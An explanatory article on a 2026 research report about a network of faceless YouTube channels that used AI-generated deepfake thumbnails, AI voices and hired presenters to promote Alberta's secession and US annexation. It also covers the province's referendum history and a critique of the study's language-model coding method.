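# The YouTube network that used deepfakes of Danielle Smith and Mark Carney to promote Alberta's secession

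## The report and the Alberta debate it entered

On 21 April 2026 the Canadian Digital Media Research Network (CDMRN), a group of researchers who study how information spreads online in Canada, published a report on 20 YouTube channels whose presenters posed as Albertans. The videos, which had drawn nearly 40 million views, promoted the secession of Alberta, an oil-rich province in western Canada, and sometimes its union with the United States. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel et al., 2026) found no evidence that any of the channels was Albertan, and could not establish where they came from or what their makers wanted. Journalists later traced several of the channels to people in the Netherlands who appear to have wanted advertising money.

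Many of the videos came with deepfakes of Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. A deepfake is an image, sound or video made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a real person. These were mainly thumbnails, the still pictures that represent a video on YouTube before anyone clicks on it, rather than fake footage of Smith or Carney speaking. Some channels used hired actors to speak, others used AI-generated voices, and a few used an AI avatar, a computer-generated presenter who appears to speak a script. According to CP24's *Network of YouTube channels pushing U.S. annexation and Alberta secession narrative*, lead author Chris Ross said that all the channels had AI-generated thumbnails but only some had avatars.

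A faceless channel is a YouTube channel whose owner stays hidden behind stock footage, AI voices or hired presenters. The format is not sinister in itself. "Slopaganda" combines "slop", slang for cheap AI output, with "propaganda". *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) set out the idea a year before the Alberta case, as a strategy distinct from older kinds of propaganda and misinformation because generative AI supplies the material. Ross and colleagues use the word for low-quality, heavily templated content that pushes political objectives through lies and exaggeration. That definition assumes a purpose, which fits a little awkwardly with a report that leaves intent open. It is safer to read slopaganda as mass-produced AI content with a political message, whatever its maker hoped to gain. "Network" also needs care, because Ross and colleagues found shared titles, clips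 and scripts across the 20 channels, which does not establish that the channels have one owner.

### Smith, Carney and the case for leaving

Smith heads Alberta's provincial government and leads its United Conservative Party. Carney grew up in Edmonton, the provincial capital, but he is a Liberal, and Liberal prime ministers have historically been unpopular in Alberta. Both opposed Alberta's independence, but Smith's position was more awkward because she had called a referendum under pressure from separatists in her own party, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). A thumbnail of Smith in front of a map that shows Alberta inside the United States therefore ties her to a cause she rejects.

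The grievances are older than either politician's time in office, and much of the quarrel is about oil and who benefits from it. Alberta has the world's fourth-largest proven oil reserves. In a 2025 McMaster University interview, *Alberta separatism*, Adrienne Davidson listed federal policies that Smith might want to change. One was equalization, through which Ottawa sends federal tax money to provinces less able to raise their own. Davidson also named environmental reviews that let the federal government hold up projects a province has approved, and weak federal support for pipelines to carry Alberta's crude across other provinces. Davidson's "hunch" was that Smith was using talk of separation to win concessions on these policies.

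Such resentment had rarely turned into votes for separatism. Former premier Jason Kenney told the Associated Press that separatist parties used to get 1% or 2% of the vote, and that anger over COVID-19 restrictions mobilised activists who later took up the separatist cause. Lori Williams, an analyst at Calgary's Mount Royal University, gave a similar account in *Could Alberta separatists tear Canada apart?* (Oladipo, 2026) and added that social media was amplifying the anger.

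The channels drew on grievances that real people held, but those grievances had not risen overall. Environics Institute's *Spotlight on Alberta 2026* (2026), which draws on an annual survey most recently conducted in February and March 2026, found that the average Albertan was much less likely than in 2019 to express "Western alienation" (the feeling that the federation treats the west unfairly). Opinion had also polarised over those years. Relations between the Alberta and federal governments were improving on paper, and on 15 May 2026 they agreed on how to carry out a deal on pipelines and carbon pricing. Six days later, as the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options pointed out, Smith announced a vote on separation.

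The videos often conflated secession with the "51st state", US President Donald Trump's phrase for a Canada absorbed into the United States. Secession would make Alberta its own country. Under a 1998 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, as summarised by the legal information site Terms.Law, no province can leave unilaterally. A clear majority vote on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate, and leaving would require a constitutional amendment. To then join the United States, Alberta would need the consent of the US Congress, which Global News reported would take a majority in the House of Representatives and, because of the filibuster, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

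Alberta's organised separatists were asking for independence. Jeffrey Rath is general counsel for Stay Free Alberta, the group behind the secession petition. After the April report, he told reporters that people promoting annexation or statehood were "not part of our movement" and that the videos were not helping it.

### From petition to ballot

Alberta's Citizen Initiative Act lets residents put a proposal before the province if they gather enough signatures. Thomas Lukaszuk, a former deputy premier, used it for a petition proposing that Alberta remain in Canada, and Mitch Sylvestre used it for one proposing that the province should "cease to be a part of Canada to become an independent state".

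The government changed the law after officials had approved Lukaszuk's application, so the two men faced different thresholds. Lukaszuk's was 10% of everyone on the electoral roll, while Sylvestre's was 10% of the people who voted in the 2023 provincial election. The figures below come from *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2025) by Elections Alberta, the independent office that runs provincial votes, and, for the independence petition, from its notice of the same title (2026).

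| | Remain in Canada (Lukaszuk) | Independence (Sylvestre) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 293,976 | 177,732 |
| Valid signatures | 438,568 | 279,337 |
| Verified signatures | 404,293 | 222,597 |
| Verified, as share of electors | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| Result announced | 1 December 2025 | 24 July 2026 |

The independence petition passed comfortably, but it would have failed under the threshold that Lukaszuk had to meet. The organisers said they had collected over 301,000 signatures, according to JURIST's *Alberta receives separation referendum petition pending verification* (2026), but Elections Alberta's initial count was 286,593. The verified total is an estimate. Staff contacted 952 signatories to complete 384 checks, then applied the result to the whole petition. Anyone who declined to confirm their details counted against the petition, so any bias in the estimate would make it too low.

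On 5 December 2025, Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench ruled that a first version of the separatists' proposal violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the Aboriginal and treaty rights of First Nations. The chief electoral officer rejected the proposal three days later. On 11 December the legislature removed the requirement that a petition be compatible with constitutional rights and allowed proponents to reapply free of charge. The separatists reapplied a day after the change took effect, according to JURIST's *Alberta judge quashes separation petition for violating First Nations right to consult*. Elections Alberta issued the new petition on 2 January 2026, with a deadline of 2 May.

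The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation and the Blackfoot Confederacy sued. On 10 April, Justice Shaina Leonard barred officials from certifying the petition until the court had reviewed the case, according to Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Received, Verification on Hold* (2026).

When the April report came out, canvassers had eleven days left to collect signatures that a judge might make worthless. The cabinet had already called a referendum for 19 October on nine other questions, about immigration, proof of citizenship for voters, and the constitution. Nobody knew whether secession would also be on the ballot, so Ross and colleagues wrote of a "potential" referendum.

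Sylvestre submitted the petition on 4 May. On 13 May Leonard quashed it, holding that the chief electoral officer should have consulted First Nations before issuing it. Leonard reasoned that the decision to issue the petition was First Nations' last chance to defend their treaty rights in court. Once a petition succeeds, the government has to act on the result, and courts treat the referendums and constitutional negotiations that follow as political matters they will not rule on.

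Smith called the ruling "incorrect in law and anti-democratic" and promised an appeal. On 21 May, without waiting for the appeal, she announced in a televised address that her government would put its own question to voters in October (Calgary Journal, *Alberta premier calls vote on whether to have binding separation referendum*, 2026). The cabinet made the wording official on 28 May.

It became Question 10. According to Elections Alberta's *Referendum*, it asked whether Alberta should stay a province or whether its government should "commence the legal process" that the constitution requires for a binding provincial vote on separation. Voters marked one of two options, the first for remaining a province and the second for starting the legal process, instead of answering yes or no. The cabinet order made the result non-binding.

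So Albertans were voting on whether to hold another vote. Smith's legal argument for this indirect approach was that a question with no binding result creates no duty to consult First Nations, so Leonard's ruling did not apply to it, according to JURIST's *Alberta to vote in new independence referendum after adverse court rulings*. There was also a political reason, since the wording covered both the successful petition to stay and the quashed petition to leave, as the radio station AM800 CKLW reported. Sylvestre's petition passed verification in July only because an appeal judge had ordered the count to go ahead, and by then the government's question had superseded it.

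With 89% of votes counted, about 75% were for remaining in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026).

### The researchers and their test for going public

CDMRN is a network of experts coordinated by the Media Ecosystem Observatory (MEO), a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. Government of Canada (2023) announced $5.5 million over three years to create the network, with $1.5 million for 2022–23 and $2 million for each of the next two years. Under that arrangement, MEO administers the network independently of the government. The three years had ended by the time of the Alberta study, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge partial funding from the Digital Citizen Initiative, a programme of the federal heritage department.

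The federal government helped pay for the report, and it is fair for Albertans who distrust Ottawa to notice that. The funding doesn't establish whether the findings are wrong, and several of them can be checked, because the videos were public and Ross and colleagues offered the transcripts to any journalist or researcher who wanted them. They objected to concealment, and wrote that advocacy for independence, in Alberta or Quebec, is legitimate expression. Rath, who has good reason to be suspicious of federal money, also disowned the videos.

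CDMRN applies four criteria to decide whether a case merits a public report, and Ross and colleagues judged that the network met them all.

- **Information manipulation.** The channels put out news-style content without disclosing who wrote it, who paid for it or where they were, and they recycled one another's clips, titles and claims.
- **Severity.** The views ran to tens of millions, and the videos contained more grievance and far more support for annexation than those of real Albertan secessionists.
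- **Public interest.** A petition drive for a referendum was under way, and Canadians had an interest in knowing which voices in it were authentic.
- **Expertise.** MEO had the software and the knowledge of Canadian politics to study the case properly.

The last of these describes the researchers rather than the incident. A case can meet all four criteria even if no one knows who is behind it or has shown that it changed anyone's mind. Severity here refers to the videos' content and view counts. An earlier version of the test, in the Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Information Incident Response Protocol* (2024), had seven criteria, including how fast an incident spreads and how large or vulnerable a population it affects. Those would have been hard to apply here because only YouTube could locate the channels' audience.

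Ross and colleagues flagged the channels as a "potential covert influence operation", meaning an organised attempt to shift political opinion while hiding who is behind it. They did so because the channels showed no link to any identifiable person or organisation, or to the secession movement in Alberta. The only person they could identify was a voice actor in Pennsylvania, who was almost certainly not in charge. This is good evidence that the people running the channels were hiding, but it doesn't show whether they wanted Alberta to secede or cared either way.

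## What the deepfake images and the videos told viewers

### The thumbnails

People browsing YouTube would have seen the channels' thumbnails before hearing any of the scripts. Ross and colleagues write that the thumbnails often placed an AI-made image of Smith or Carney in front of a map that showed some combination of western provinces as part of the United States. MobileSyrup's *Fake YouTube videos promoting U.S. annexation, separatism to Albertans* quoted two of the captions, "Goodbye Canada!" and "Major Crisis is Near!", and described a smiling Smith and an aghast Carney.

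The image of Smith smiling next to such a map suggests that she wanted what it shows. But when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called Alberta a "natural partner" for the United States in January 2026, Smith's spokesperson replied that the overwhelming majority of Albertans had no interest in statehood. Smith wanted "a strong and sovereign Alberta within a united Canada", according to Bloomberg Government's *Alberta Premier Rejects US Statehood in Swipe at Bessent* (2026).

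YouTube shows thumbnails in rows on its home page, in search results and beside the video a viewer is watching, each with little more than a title and a channel name. The uploader can supply any image, even one that does not appear in the video. Viewers choose among many thumbnails in a few seconds, which rewards uploaders who use the most startling images. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined a different group of 26 AI-driven political channels and found that they also relied on sensational thumbnails and titles to maximise engagement.

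Many of the channel names could also pass for those of small news outlets. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1481* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, lists all 20 names, including Canadian Reporter, Cdn Bulletin, MapleTalk News and Canada Alert. Someone scrolling past would see a politician's face, a map, an alarming headline and what looked like a news brand.

In October 2025 the Canadian Reporter posted a video whose headline mentioned a signed "Wexit" (western Canadian exit) deal. The video did not discuss one, and a Canadian Press fact check, published as Calgary Journal's *Fact File* (2025), found that no official deal existed. Only people who watched to the end had a chance of noticing its absence from the video. The channel's description included a disclaimer that its videos might explore "unverified information", but someone scrolling through a feed would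 not see it.

YouTube counts a view when somebody plays a video, so the 40 million views exclude people who saw only a thumbnail. Only YouTube and the channels' owners could know how many there were.

Nobody has tested how many viewers these images fooled. Few people would think that Smith had posed in front of a map of an American Alberta. The pictures are obvious composites, and MobileSyrup compared them to the AI images that advertise fake miracle treatments, which plenty of viewers have learned to ignore. The false events that the images suggest are probably more of a problem than the faked likenesses, because a viewer can recognise an image as artificial and still come away thinking that something dramatic has happened between Alberta and Washington.

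An earlier advertisement for annexation did not use AI. blogTO's *Billboard promoting Canadian province as 51st U.S. state sparks backlash* (2025) described a February 2025 billboard, reportedly in the central Alberta town of Bowden, that showed Smith with Trump during her visit to his Florida resort and read "Tell Danielle! Let's Join the USA!" The billboard was plainly an advertisement and its slogan implied that Smith needed persuading, while the thumbnails looked like news of something that had already happened.

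Ross and colleagues do not name the tool that made the images or describe any forensic test of them, and the AI Incident Database lists the developers as unknown. The Canadian Press had independently judged the Canadian Reporter's thumbnails to be AI-generated about five months earlier, so the description doesn't depend on one team's judgment. The description leaves open whether a given picture was wholly synthetic or an edited photograph.

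### Six new states and an invented poll

The Canadian Reporter was the largest channel in the network, with more than 90,000 subscribers and 15 million views. Its most popular video, with 710,000 views, opens with the claim that the western provinces have "dropped a political bombshell" by declaring moves towards "the 51st through 56th statehoods".

No province had declared anything of the kind. The count was also wrong, because the 51st to the 56th would be six states and western Canada has four provinces (British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba). Another video on the same channel announced the same four provinces as the 51st to 54th states.

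Fifty seconds later the narrator says that 65% of Albertans, 61% of Saskatchewan residents and 58% of Manitobans are "openly supporting separation or even U.S. statehood". The narrator names no pollster, date or sample size, and Ross and colleagues found no published poll with these numbers. The 65% would include both people who want Alberta to be independent and people who want it to become a U.S. state, although each group might vote against the other's plan.

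The figures look plausible at first. Environics Institute's *The Prairies and B.C. in Confederation* (2025) reports that residents of the Prairie provinces, most notably Saskatchewan and Alberta, are typically among the most dissatisfied with their place in Canada. Whoever wrote the script put Alberta first and Manitoba last, and used numbers like 61 and 58 that look like survey results. The next line tries to preempt doubt by claiming that anyone who still calls this fringe is blind, lying or hoping that everyone else "stays clueless".

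Real polls put support for leaving at less than half the video's 65%, or slightly more than half at the highest. In a February 2026 Angus Reid Institute survey, 29% of Albertans said they would vote to separate and 65% said they would vote to stay, according to CP24's *Most Albertans would vote to stay in Canada, Angus Reid survey finds* (2026). The 65% for staying matches the video's figure for leaving, presumably by coincidence. Most of those who would vote to separate were only leaning that way, while most of those who would vote to stay were sure of their choice. Ipsos found 28% for leaving in January and 18% later that year, according to Global News' *Alberta separatism support drops sharply from early 2026*. An undated CityNews poll found that nearly one in four Albertans supported sovereignty, according to Seek Your Sounds' *Vast majority of residents would remain in Canada if referendum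 held*.

The highest of these real figures came after Smith announced the October question. In Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026), 35% of Albertans said they would vote for it and 60% said they would vote against it. The question was about starting a legal process, which is easier to support than leaving, and half of those polled found it confusing. When the pollster asked whether to stay or leave, 67% chose to stay. In the October vote, just under 25% backed a binding referendum, by BNN Bloomberg's count.

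An Angus Reid survey from May 2025, cited by the Canadian Press, found that 34% of people in Saskatchewan supported leaving, compared with the 61% claimed in the video. There is less evidence to compare with the Manitoba figure, but a 2025 Environics Institute survey found that a clear majority across the western provinces wanted to stay in Canada. It also found real discontent, with two in five westerners agreeing that the West might be better off on its own. On American statehood, MobileSyrup cited an Angus Reid finding that 90% of Canadians opposed annexation, though opinion in Alberta may differ from the national figure.

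The 710,000-view video was part of a pattern of what Ross and colleagues call "frequent and obvious lies" across the network, usually made by drawing a conclusion that a real news story could not support. In the October 2025 video about the supposed deal, the Canadian Reporter's narrator also said, again with no source, that polling showed over half of Saskatchewan supporting "autonomy" if Ottawa kept its carbon taxes. In another network video, the narrator claimed to have talked to people in three British Columbia towns, but the speaker was an actor in Pennsylvania.

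The Canadian Press found the same practice on Canadian Zone, a similar channel that is not among the 20. A video from 9 August 2025 described a press conference the day before at which Smith supposedly set out a framework for separation, with Saskatchewan leaders present. Smith's official itinerary listed her as on holiday, and no such event appears on the YouTube channel where the province posts its news conferences. The script also referred to "Trudeau's government", about five months after Justin Trudeau resigned as prime minister.

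Examples like these can show that a channel lied, but not how often. Ross and colleagues measured how the videos framed Alberta and did not count false statements. Their measure can't replace such a count, because a complaint about Ottawa can be true.

### Measuring grievance and annexation

The researchers downloaded and transcribed 4,474 videos from the 20 channels, going back to 1 May 2025. They split the transcripts into 72,942 one-minute segments, about 16 per video, and used a language model to label each one. The model was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and was small enough for the team to run on Canadian academic computers.

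The model classified each segment by whether the speaker portrayed Alberta as a victim of unfair treatment and, if so, whether the complaint was political, economic or cultural. It also classified whether the speaker explicitly advocated that Alberta join the United States. The team applied the same process to six real Albertan secessionist channels and one control, *Real Talk*, a daily Albertan talk show hosted by Ryan Jespersen that does not favour secession.

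Some of the network's channels also covered unrelated subjects, so the researchers limited the results to material connected with Alberta.

| Share of segments | Network (20 channels) | Authentic channels (6) | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance framing | 65% | 40% | about 1.6 | 25 points |
| Favourable to US annexation | 7% | 0.6% | about 12 | 6.4 points |

The first ratio is 65 divided by 40, or 1.63, which the researchers described as "roughly 60% more". The second is 7 divided by 0.6, or 11.7. Both 7 and 0.6 are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 10 to nearly 14. Ross told CP24 it was "10 to 12 times".

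The ratios can be misleading without the underlying shares. Only 7% of the segments treated annexation favourably, although The Peak's *Viral YouTube campaign pitches Albertans on joining U.S* described the channels as "actively trying to get Alberta to become a U.S. state". In a typical 16-minute video, a viewer would have heard about ten minutes of grievance and one minute in favour of joining the United States. A viewer of the authentic channels would have needed about ten videos of that length to hear one minute in favour. The network mostly promoted resentment of Ottawa, overwhelmingly on political and economic rather than cultural grounds. The thumbnails may have given annexation more prominence than the scripts did, since they repeatedly showed maps of American provinces, but the researchers did not code the images.

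Grievance was also the main theme the network shared with the real movement, appearing in two fifths of the segments on the authentic channels. The two groups differed mainly on annexation.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The labels are the weakest part of the measurement. Ross and colleagues checked a sample against their own reading of the transcripts but published no error rate. This matters most for annexation, because the authentic channels' share is only 0.6% and a few mistakes would change it substantially. Errors matter little for grievance, where both shares are large. If the model wrongly flagged five segments in every thousand in both groups, the true shares for annexation would be 6.5% and 0.1%, a ratio of 65. If it instead missed half of the favourable mentions on the authentic channels, their true share would be 1.2% and the ratio about 6. The network's share is much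 higher in both cases, but "12 times" is only a rough estimate.

It is also unclear how strictly the model applied its definition. The researchers meant the label for explicit advocacy and say they used a conservative threshold. But one of their two published examples is a Canadian Reporter passage announcing that four provinces have declared their intent to become US states if Ottawa keeps blocking independence. This false report is favourable to joining the United States, but the narrator doesn't argue for it. In the other example, from a channel called RedVox TV, a speaker suggests that Albertans might be better off as Americans. "Favourable mention" seems a fairer description of the 7% than "advocacy".

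The researchers also define the grievance figure in two inconsistent ways. In the caption to their chart, it is a share of the segments that mention Alberta. In the annex, it is a share of all segments from any video that mentions Alberta at least once. If a 16-minute video mentioned Alberta in four of its minutes, all of them aggrieved, and spent the other twelve on American tariffs, it would score 100% by the caption's definition and 25% by the annex's. The annex's definition is probably the right one, because the main text uses the same wording when it gives the results.

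The annex's definition could also bias the comparison. A real Albertan host who talks for two hours about everything from pipelines to hockey would get a lower grievance score than a tightly scripted video on one theme, even if the host is just as angry about Alberta. Ross and colleagues found that the authentic channels varied more in format and language than the network's, so part of the gap between 65% and 40% may come from comparing conversation with scripts.

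The comparison group has only six channels, and the researchers give no rule for choosing them. One, Unacceptable Fringe, appears to be a poor fit. The study counts it as an authentic channel, but its host, Derek Smith, has said he doesn't believe in "full-blown Alberta separatism", according to Deaville and Meyers-Riczu in *How AI-Generated Music Anthems Are Supporting Alberta Separatism*. His limited support for separatism might lower the group's scores.

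Unacceptable Fringe would have lowered the six-channel average most if it had scored zero on both measures. In that case, if each channel had equal weight, the other five would have averaged 48% for grievance and 0.72% for annexation. Compared with those five, the network's ratios would both be a sixth lower. The grievance ratio would fall to about 1.4 and the gap would narrow from 25 points to 17, but favourable talk of annexation would still be nearly ten times as common on the network.

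The network's scores also need careful interpretation, because its videos often included clips from news broadcasts and authentic secessionist channels. Some of the speech that the model labelled may therefore have come from real Albertans. The channels' operators chose those clips, so it is reasonable to count the result as their message, but the 65% doesn't measure only what their scriptwriters wrote. The researchers had also picked the 20 channels partly because their titles closely matched the Canadian Reporter's, which makes a high level of outrage less surprising. The figures describe this set of channels and can't be generalized to all AI-made content about Alberta.

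None of these problems is likely to eliminate the annexation gap. The grievance gap is less certain, and a more careful study could easily find it smaller.

### The secessionists' reaction

If the videos were propaganda for Alberta's independence movement, parts of that movement did not welcome them. Rath, the Stay Free Alberta lawyer who disowned the annexation message, told CP24 that "we wish to be a free and independent country". Videos that treat independence and U.S. statehood as interchangeable are unhelpful to that aim because they let opponents argue that a vote to leave Canada is really a vote to join Trump's United States.

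Rath's own record is less clear. In 2025, when he was planning to meet White House officials, The American Spectator's *Alberta, Not Canada, Would Be a Great US State* described him as "agitating for annexation" in a video that the American activist Charlie Kirk had shared. He may have changed his mind, or the conservative magazine may have overstated his view. Either way, the idea of an American Alberta was already circulating among real people before most of these videos appeared, as the Bowden billboard also shows. The network gave the idea far more airtime than the movement's own YouTube channels did.

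Joe Trotz, an independence supporter in the Crowsnest Pass in southern Alberta, objected to the dishonesty. He told CTV News, in an interview that CP24 carried, that "facts are facts" and that people should get them and make up their own minds. Sylvestre, who led the independence petition, called the issue "overblown" when asked about the AI videos and the claims of foreign influence, according to Deaville and Meyers-Riczu.

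The separatist movement also made its own AI material. Sylvestre had posted a playlist of pro-independence anthems, and Deaville and Meyers-Riczu describe an AI-generated music video, "Sovereign Steel", that separatists showed at a promotional event in 2025 and that Unacceptable Fringe later shared. It includes an image of Smith and depicts Carney as a king in a crown. Jason Coursey, an American, made the video and credited his collaborators in its description. Another creator, John Bolton, told viewers how he had used AI to write an Alberta anthem. The network was therefore not alone in using AI-made pictures of the two leaders. But Coursey and Bolton put their names to their work, and nobody would have mistaken a rock video of Carney in a crown for news.

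## How the videos were made

Researchers and reporters have used the finished videos, accounts from some of the presenters, and studies of similar channels to work out how the network operated. They have identified most of the components of a video, but have much weaker evidence of who combined them, in what order and with which software.

### From headline to upload

In October 2025 at least two videos falsely announced a deal for western provinces to leave Canada. One was the "Wexit" video from the Canadian Reporter, a channel hosted by a hired voice actor. The Canadian Press found the other on TikTok, where it had more than a million views and the caption "Alberta & Saskatchewan Just OFFICIALLY Made An EXIT DEAL That SHOCKED Canada!" Its presenter was an avatar from HeyGen, a commercial service that generates talking figures. No one has shown that the same people made both videos, but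 either a person or an avatar could evidently present the same invented story, and most other parts of a video were just as easy to swap.

| Stage | What the evidence shows | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| News item | The videos took up the headlines of the day | How the makers chose their stories |
| Script | It exaggerated the news, and channels repeated one another's claims word for word | That AI wrote some or all of it |
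| Voice | An AI voice, an AI avatar or a human presenter | Why a channel used one and not another |
| Footage | Clips from news broadcasts and real secessionists' channels, often the same clips on several channels | That the makers worked from a shared template |
| Thumbnail | An AI-made picture of a politician, often with a map | Which software produced it |
| Title | Near-identical wording on several channels | Who wrote it first and who copied it |
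| Upload | Similar material appeared on many channels | That software handled the distribution |

The order of the stages is also a guess. The Canadian Reporter's headline was about a signed deal that the narrator never discussed, which suggests that the title and script came from different sources. Someone may have copied a title that had done well elsewhere and attached it to whatever script was ready. The mismatch may also have been deliberate bait.

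Adding an invented detail to a real subject is also common outside YouTube. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that earned advertising money from made-up news. It checked 5,894 posts on the pages aimed at Canadians and found 54% false or unsupported. The posts typically paired a real topic with a fabricated quote or statistic, much like the invented poll in the Canadian Reporter's most popular video. The pages also reused one story template for politicians from opposing parties. The Facebook figure can't replace the missing count of false statements on the Alberta channels, but it gives some idea of what such a count might find.

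The number of videos does not show that AI wrote the scripts, because one diligent writer per channel could have kept up without it. The 4,474 videos that Ross and colleagues collected appeared over about eleven months. That is about 13 videos a day across the network, or roughly three and a half hours of footage, but each channel averaged only one video every day and a half. A 16-minute script runs to about 2,400 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and fewer if clips take up some of the time.

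The wording is somewhat better evidence. The Canadian Press noticed repetitive phrasing, factual errors and a lack of sources in the scripts of similar channels, and took these as signs of AI tools. Careless human writers produce all three too, so the signs justify suspicion but don't prove that AI was used.

Ross and colleagues described the work of finding news clips, cutting them and fitting them to the narration as "significant". They suspected that automated processes then spread the results across channels. That would explain why the same clips kept appearing, since reusing a trimmed clip takes almost no effort. However, the team judged the effort from the finished videos, and editing software may have done more of the work than they assumed.

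### Three kinds of narration

On five of the 20 channels, people filmed themselves performing the script, and the videos often cut away to news clips while they talked. One of these channels, the Canadian Reporter, drew more than a third of the network's views. Most of the other channels used AI voice-overs, and a few used avatars.

All three kinds of narrator made mistakes that a Canadian commentator would be unlikely to make. One called the Alberta Prosperity Project, a real group that campaigns for independence, the "Atlanta prosperity project". In CP24's *Co-ordinated network of fake YouTube channels pushing Alberta secession and US annexation* (2026), Ross attributed this slip to the paid voice actor in Pennsylvania, who also mispronounced city names. The script may well have had the name right. An American reading quickly could easily say "Atlanta", but someone who had spent months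 in the movement would probably have re-recorded the line.

A human narrator in the network and the HeyGen avatar on TikTok both mispronounced Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan, which Canadians rhyme with "China". The mistake is a good sign that a voice is not local, but it doesn't show whether the voice is human.

In one video the voice says the word "cough" where the script evidently called for the narrator to cough. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, but text-to-speech software can read out whatever is on the page. The writer had apparently tried to make the narration sound spontaneous, and nobody caught the error before the video went up.

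About four and a half minutes later in the same video, the narrator jokes that Dallas Brodie, an independent member of British Columbia's legislature, normally talks "like he is reading from the hotel pillow menu", although Brodie is a woman. The error was probably in the script, which would mean that the writer as well as the narrator lacked basic knowledge of the politics.

Ross and colleagues collected these examples by listening to popular videos. They describe the pattern as consistent across hundreds of videos but give no error rate, and real hosts also misspeak. The errors are also better evidence about the narrators than about the channels' owners, because an Albertan who typed a script into a cheap voice generator could publish a video that mispronounced Regina. The mistakes do undermine the channels' pretence that the narrator was a well-informed local who cared about the cause.

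### From AI news readers to hired faces

Forty-two AI-generated YouTube channels were already posing as Canadian news sources in mid-2025, according to *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, a July 2025 study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The lab analysed 771 of their videos about Canada. The most common subject was the recounts that followed the April 2025 federal election. Other subjects included Alberta, support for Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, and Smith's disputes with Ottawa. The videos received more than five million views before YouTube removed them.

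The timing suggests the makers followed public interest. Google searches for "Alberta separatism" and "Alberta independence" peaked between 27 April and 3 May 2025, and Ross and colleagues found no videos of the kind they were studying on any of the 20 channels before 1 May. The dates are weak evidence of motive, because a business looking for clicks would start at such a moment and a political campaign might too.

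The lab also found that channels reused scripts. Within a few days, three channels posted videos under the same title, which claimed that Carney had teared up at a "shocking ruling" by the governor general on the election results. The scripts differed only in small changes of wording, which are easy to automate. The most viewed version drew 220,000 views.

Some of the election videos contained errors that look like AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model generates as if they were fact. Seventeen cast doubt on the vote in Vancouver South, claiming that ballots were missing or outnumbered voters. No district had that name in the 2025 election because officials had renamed it. Others alleged an unexplained surge in advance votes for the Liberals in Halton Hills, although Elections Canada did not publish advance votes by party.

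The Vancouver South error and Canadian Zone's reference to "Trudeau's government" would both have been correct a year earlier. Language models learn from text that stops at a certain date, so they tend to make this kind of mistake without newer information. A person who copied from an old article could make it too.

Content farms turn out large amounts of cheap material to attract clicks. By November 2025, when the Canadian Press published its investigation, some had begun to put real people on screen. The news agency examined three channels called the Canadian Reporter, Canadian Zone and The Effect Reporter. The last two had been on YouTube for years but seem to have started using human hosts in August 2025.

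Reverse image searches linked the hosts to people who advertised themselves as actors or voice-over artists. The Canadian Reporter introduced its host as "reporter Andrew Wilson", but his photograph matched one on the website of the voice actor in Pennsylvania, whose listed services included on-camera performance and "channel branding" for YouTube. The host of Canadian Zone was another American, and the background in his personal videos matched the channel's. Three people appeared to have hosted The Effect Reporter, and their profiles suggested that they lived in the United States, South Africa and Canada.

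Ross and colleagues suspect that the channels hired people because in July 2025, a month before the hosts appeared, YouTube tightened its restrictions on earning money from mass-produced or repetitive videos. Some viewers also preferred a human host, which gave the channels another reason to hire one. Under what was apparently the first Canadian Zone video with its human host, one person wrote, "Nice to see your face — feels less clickbaity", and another said that people were getting tired of AI.

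In 2020 the Digital Forensic Research Lab and the technology site CNET investigated a group of YouTube channels and found that many used voice-over actors to read scripts taken from fringe political websites. Cheap AI could not yet write a passable script then. Hiring presenters in 2025 may therefore have been a return to an older method as much as a way around a new rule.

Canadian Zone's owner, Zone Media, denied using AI or automation and described itself as "a legitimate media network team" that relied on verified sources. A spokesperson said the channel had removed its videos on western separation after a "routine content review" and called them "commentary, not advocacy". The claim about sources is hard to believe because the channel reported on a press conference that Smith apparently never held. The denial of AI use is harder to check because nobody outside the company has seen how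 it wrote its scripts.

The Canadian Press found that some videos from the Canadian Reporter and Effect Reporter leaned left and others leaned right, and that they included many exaggerated stories about the trade war with the United States. According to *The Dishonest Online Campaign to Support Alberta Separatism* (Rusnell, 2026), this investigation prompted a closer study.

### What the presenters said

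The Canadian Press tried to reach five apparent hosts. One said she could not discuss the channel, the Pennsylvania actor agreed to answer questions by email but did not, and the other three never replied. CBC News, the public broadcaster's news service, had more success after the April report. Its reporter Eric Szeto described the interviews in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026).

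One presenter really was from Calgary. He was a voice actor who thought he was applying for freelance work, and one of his audition scripts was about Alberta separatism. He sent in his recording and got no work from it, but the footage later appeared on YouTube. National Observer's *Alberta separatism is the latest niche for disinformation merchants* (2026) describes presumably the same man, a former Calgary radio host who said that one of the channels had used his audition tape without his consent.

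Szeto also quoted the Calgary actor as saying that "these guys from the Netherlands hired me", which seems inconsistent with an audition that didn't lead to any work. He may have meant only that they had approached him. The actor gave the CBC contacts and scripts, so there is some evidence for his story beyond his own word. If his account is right, the channel got a real Calgarian's voice without paying for it.

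Three other presenters the CBC found were American. One was a former professional golfer in Indiana who had become a voice actor. He told Szeto he had not known he was part of a misinformation campaign. When Szeto asked whether he had dealt with anyone in the Netherlands, he answered "very possibly".

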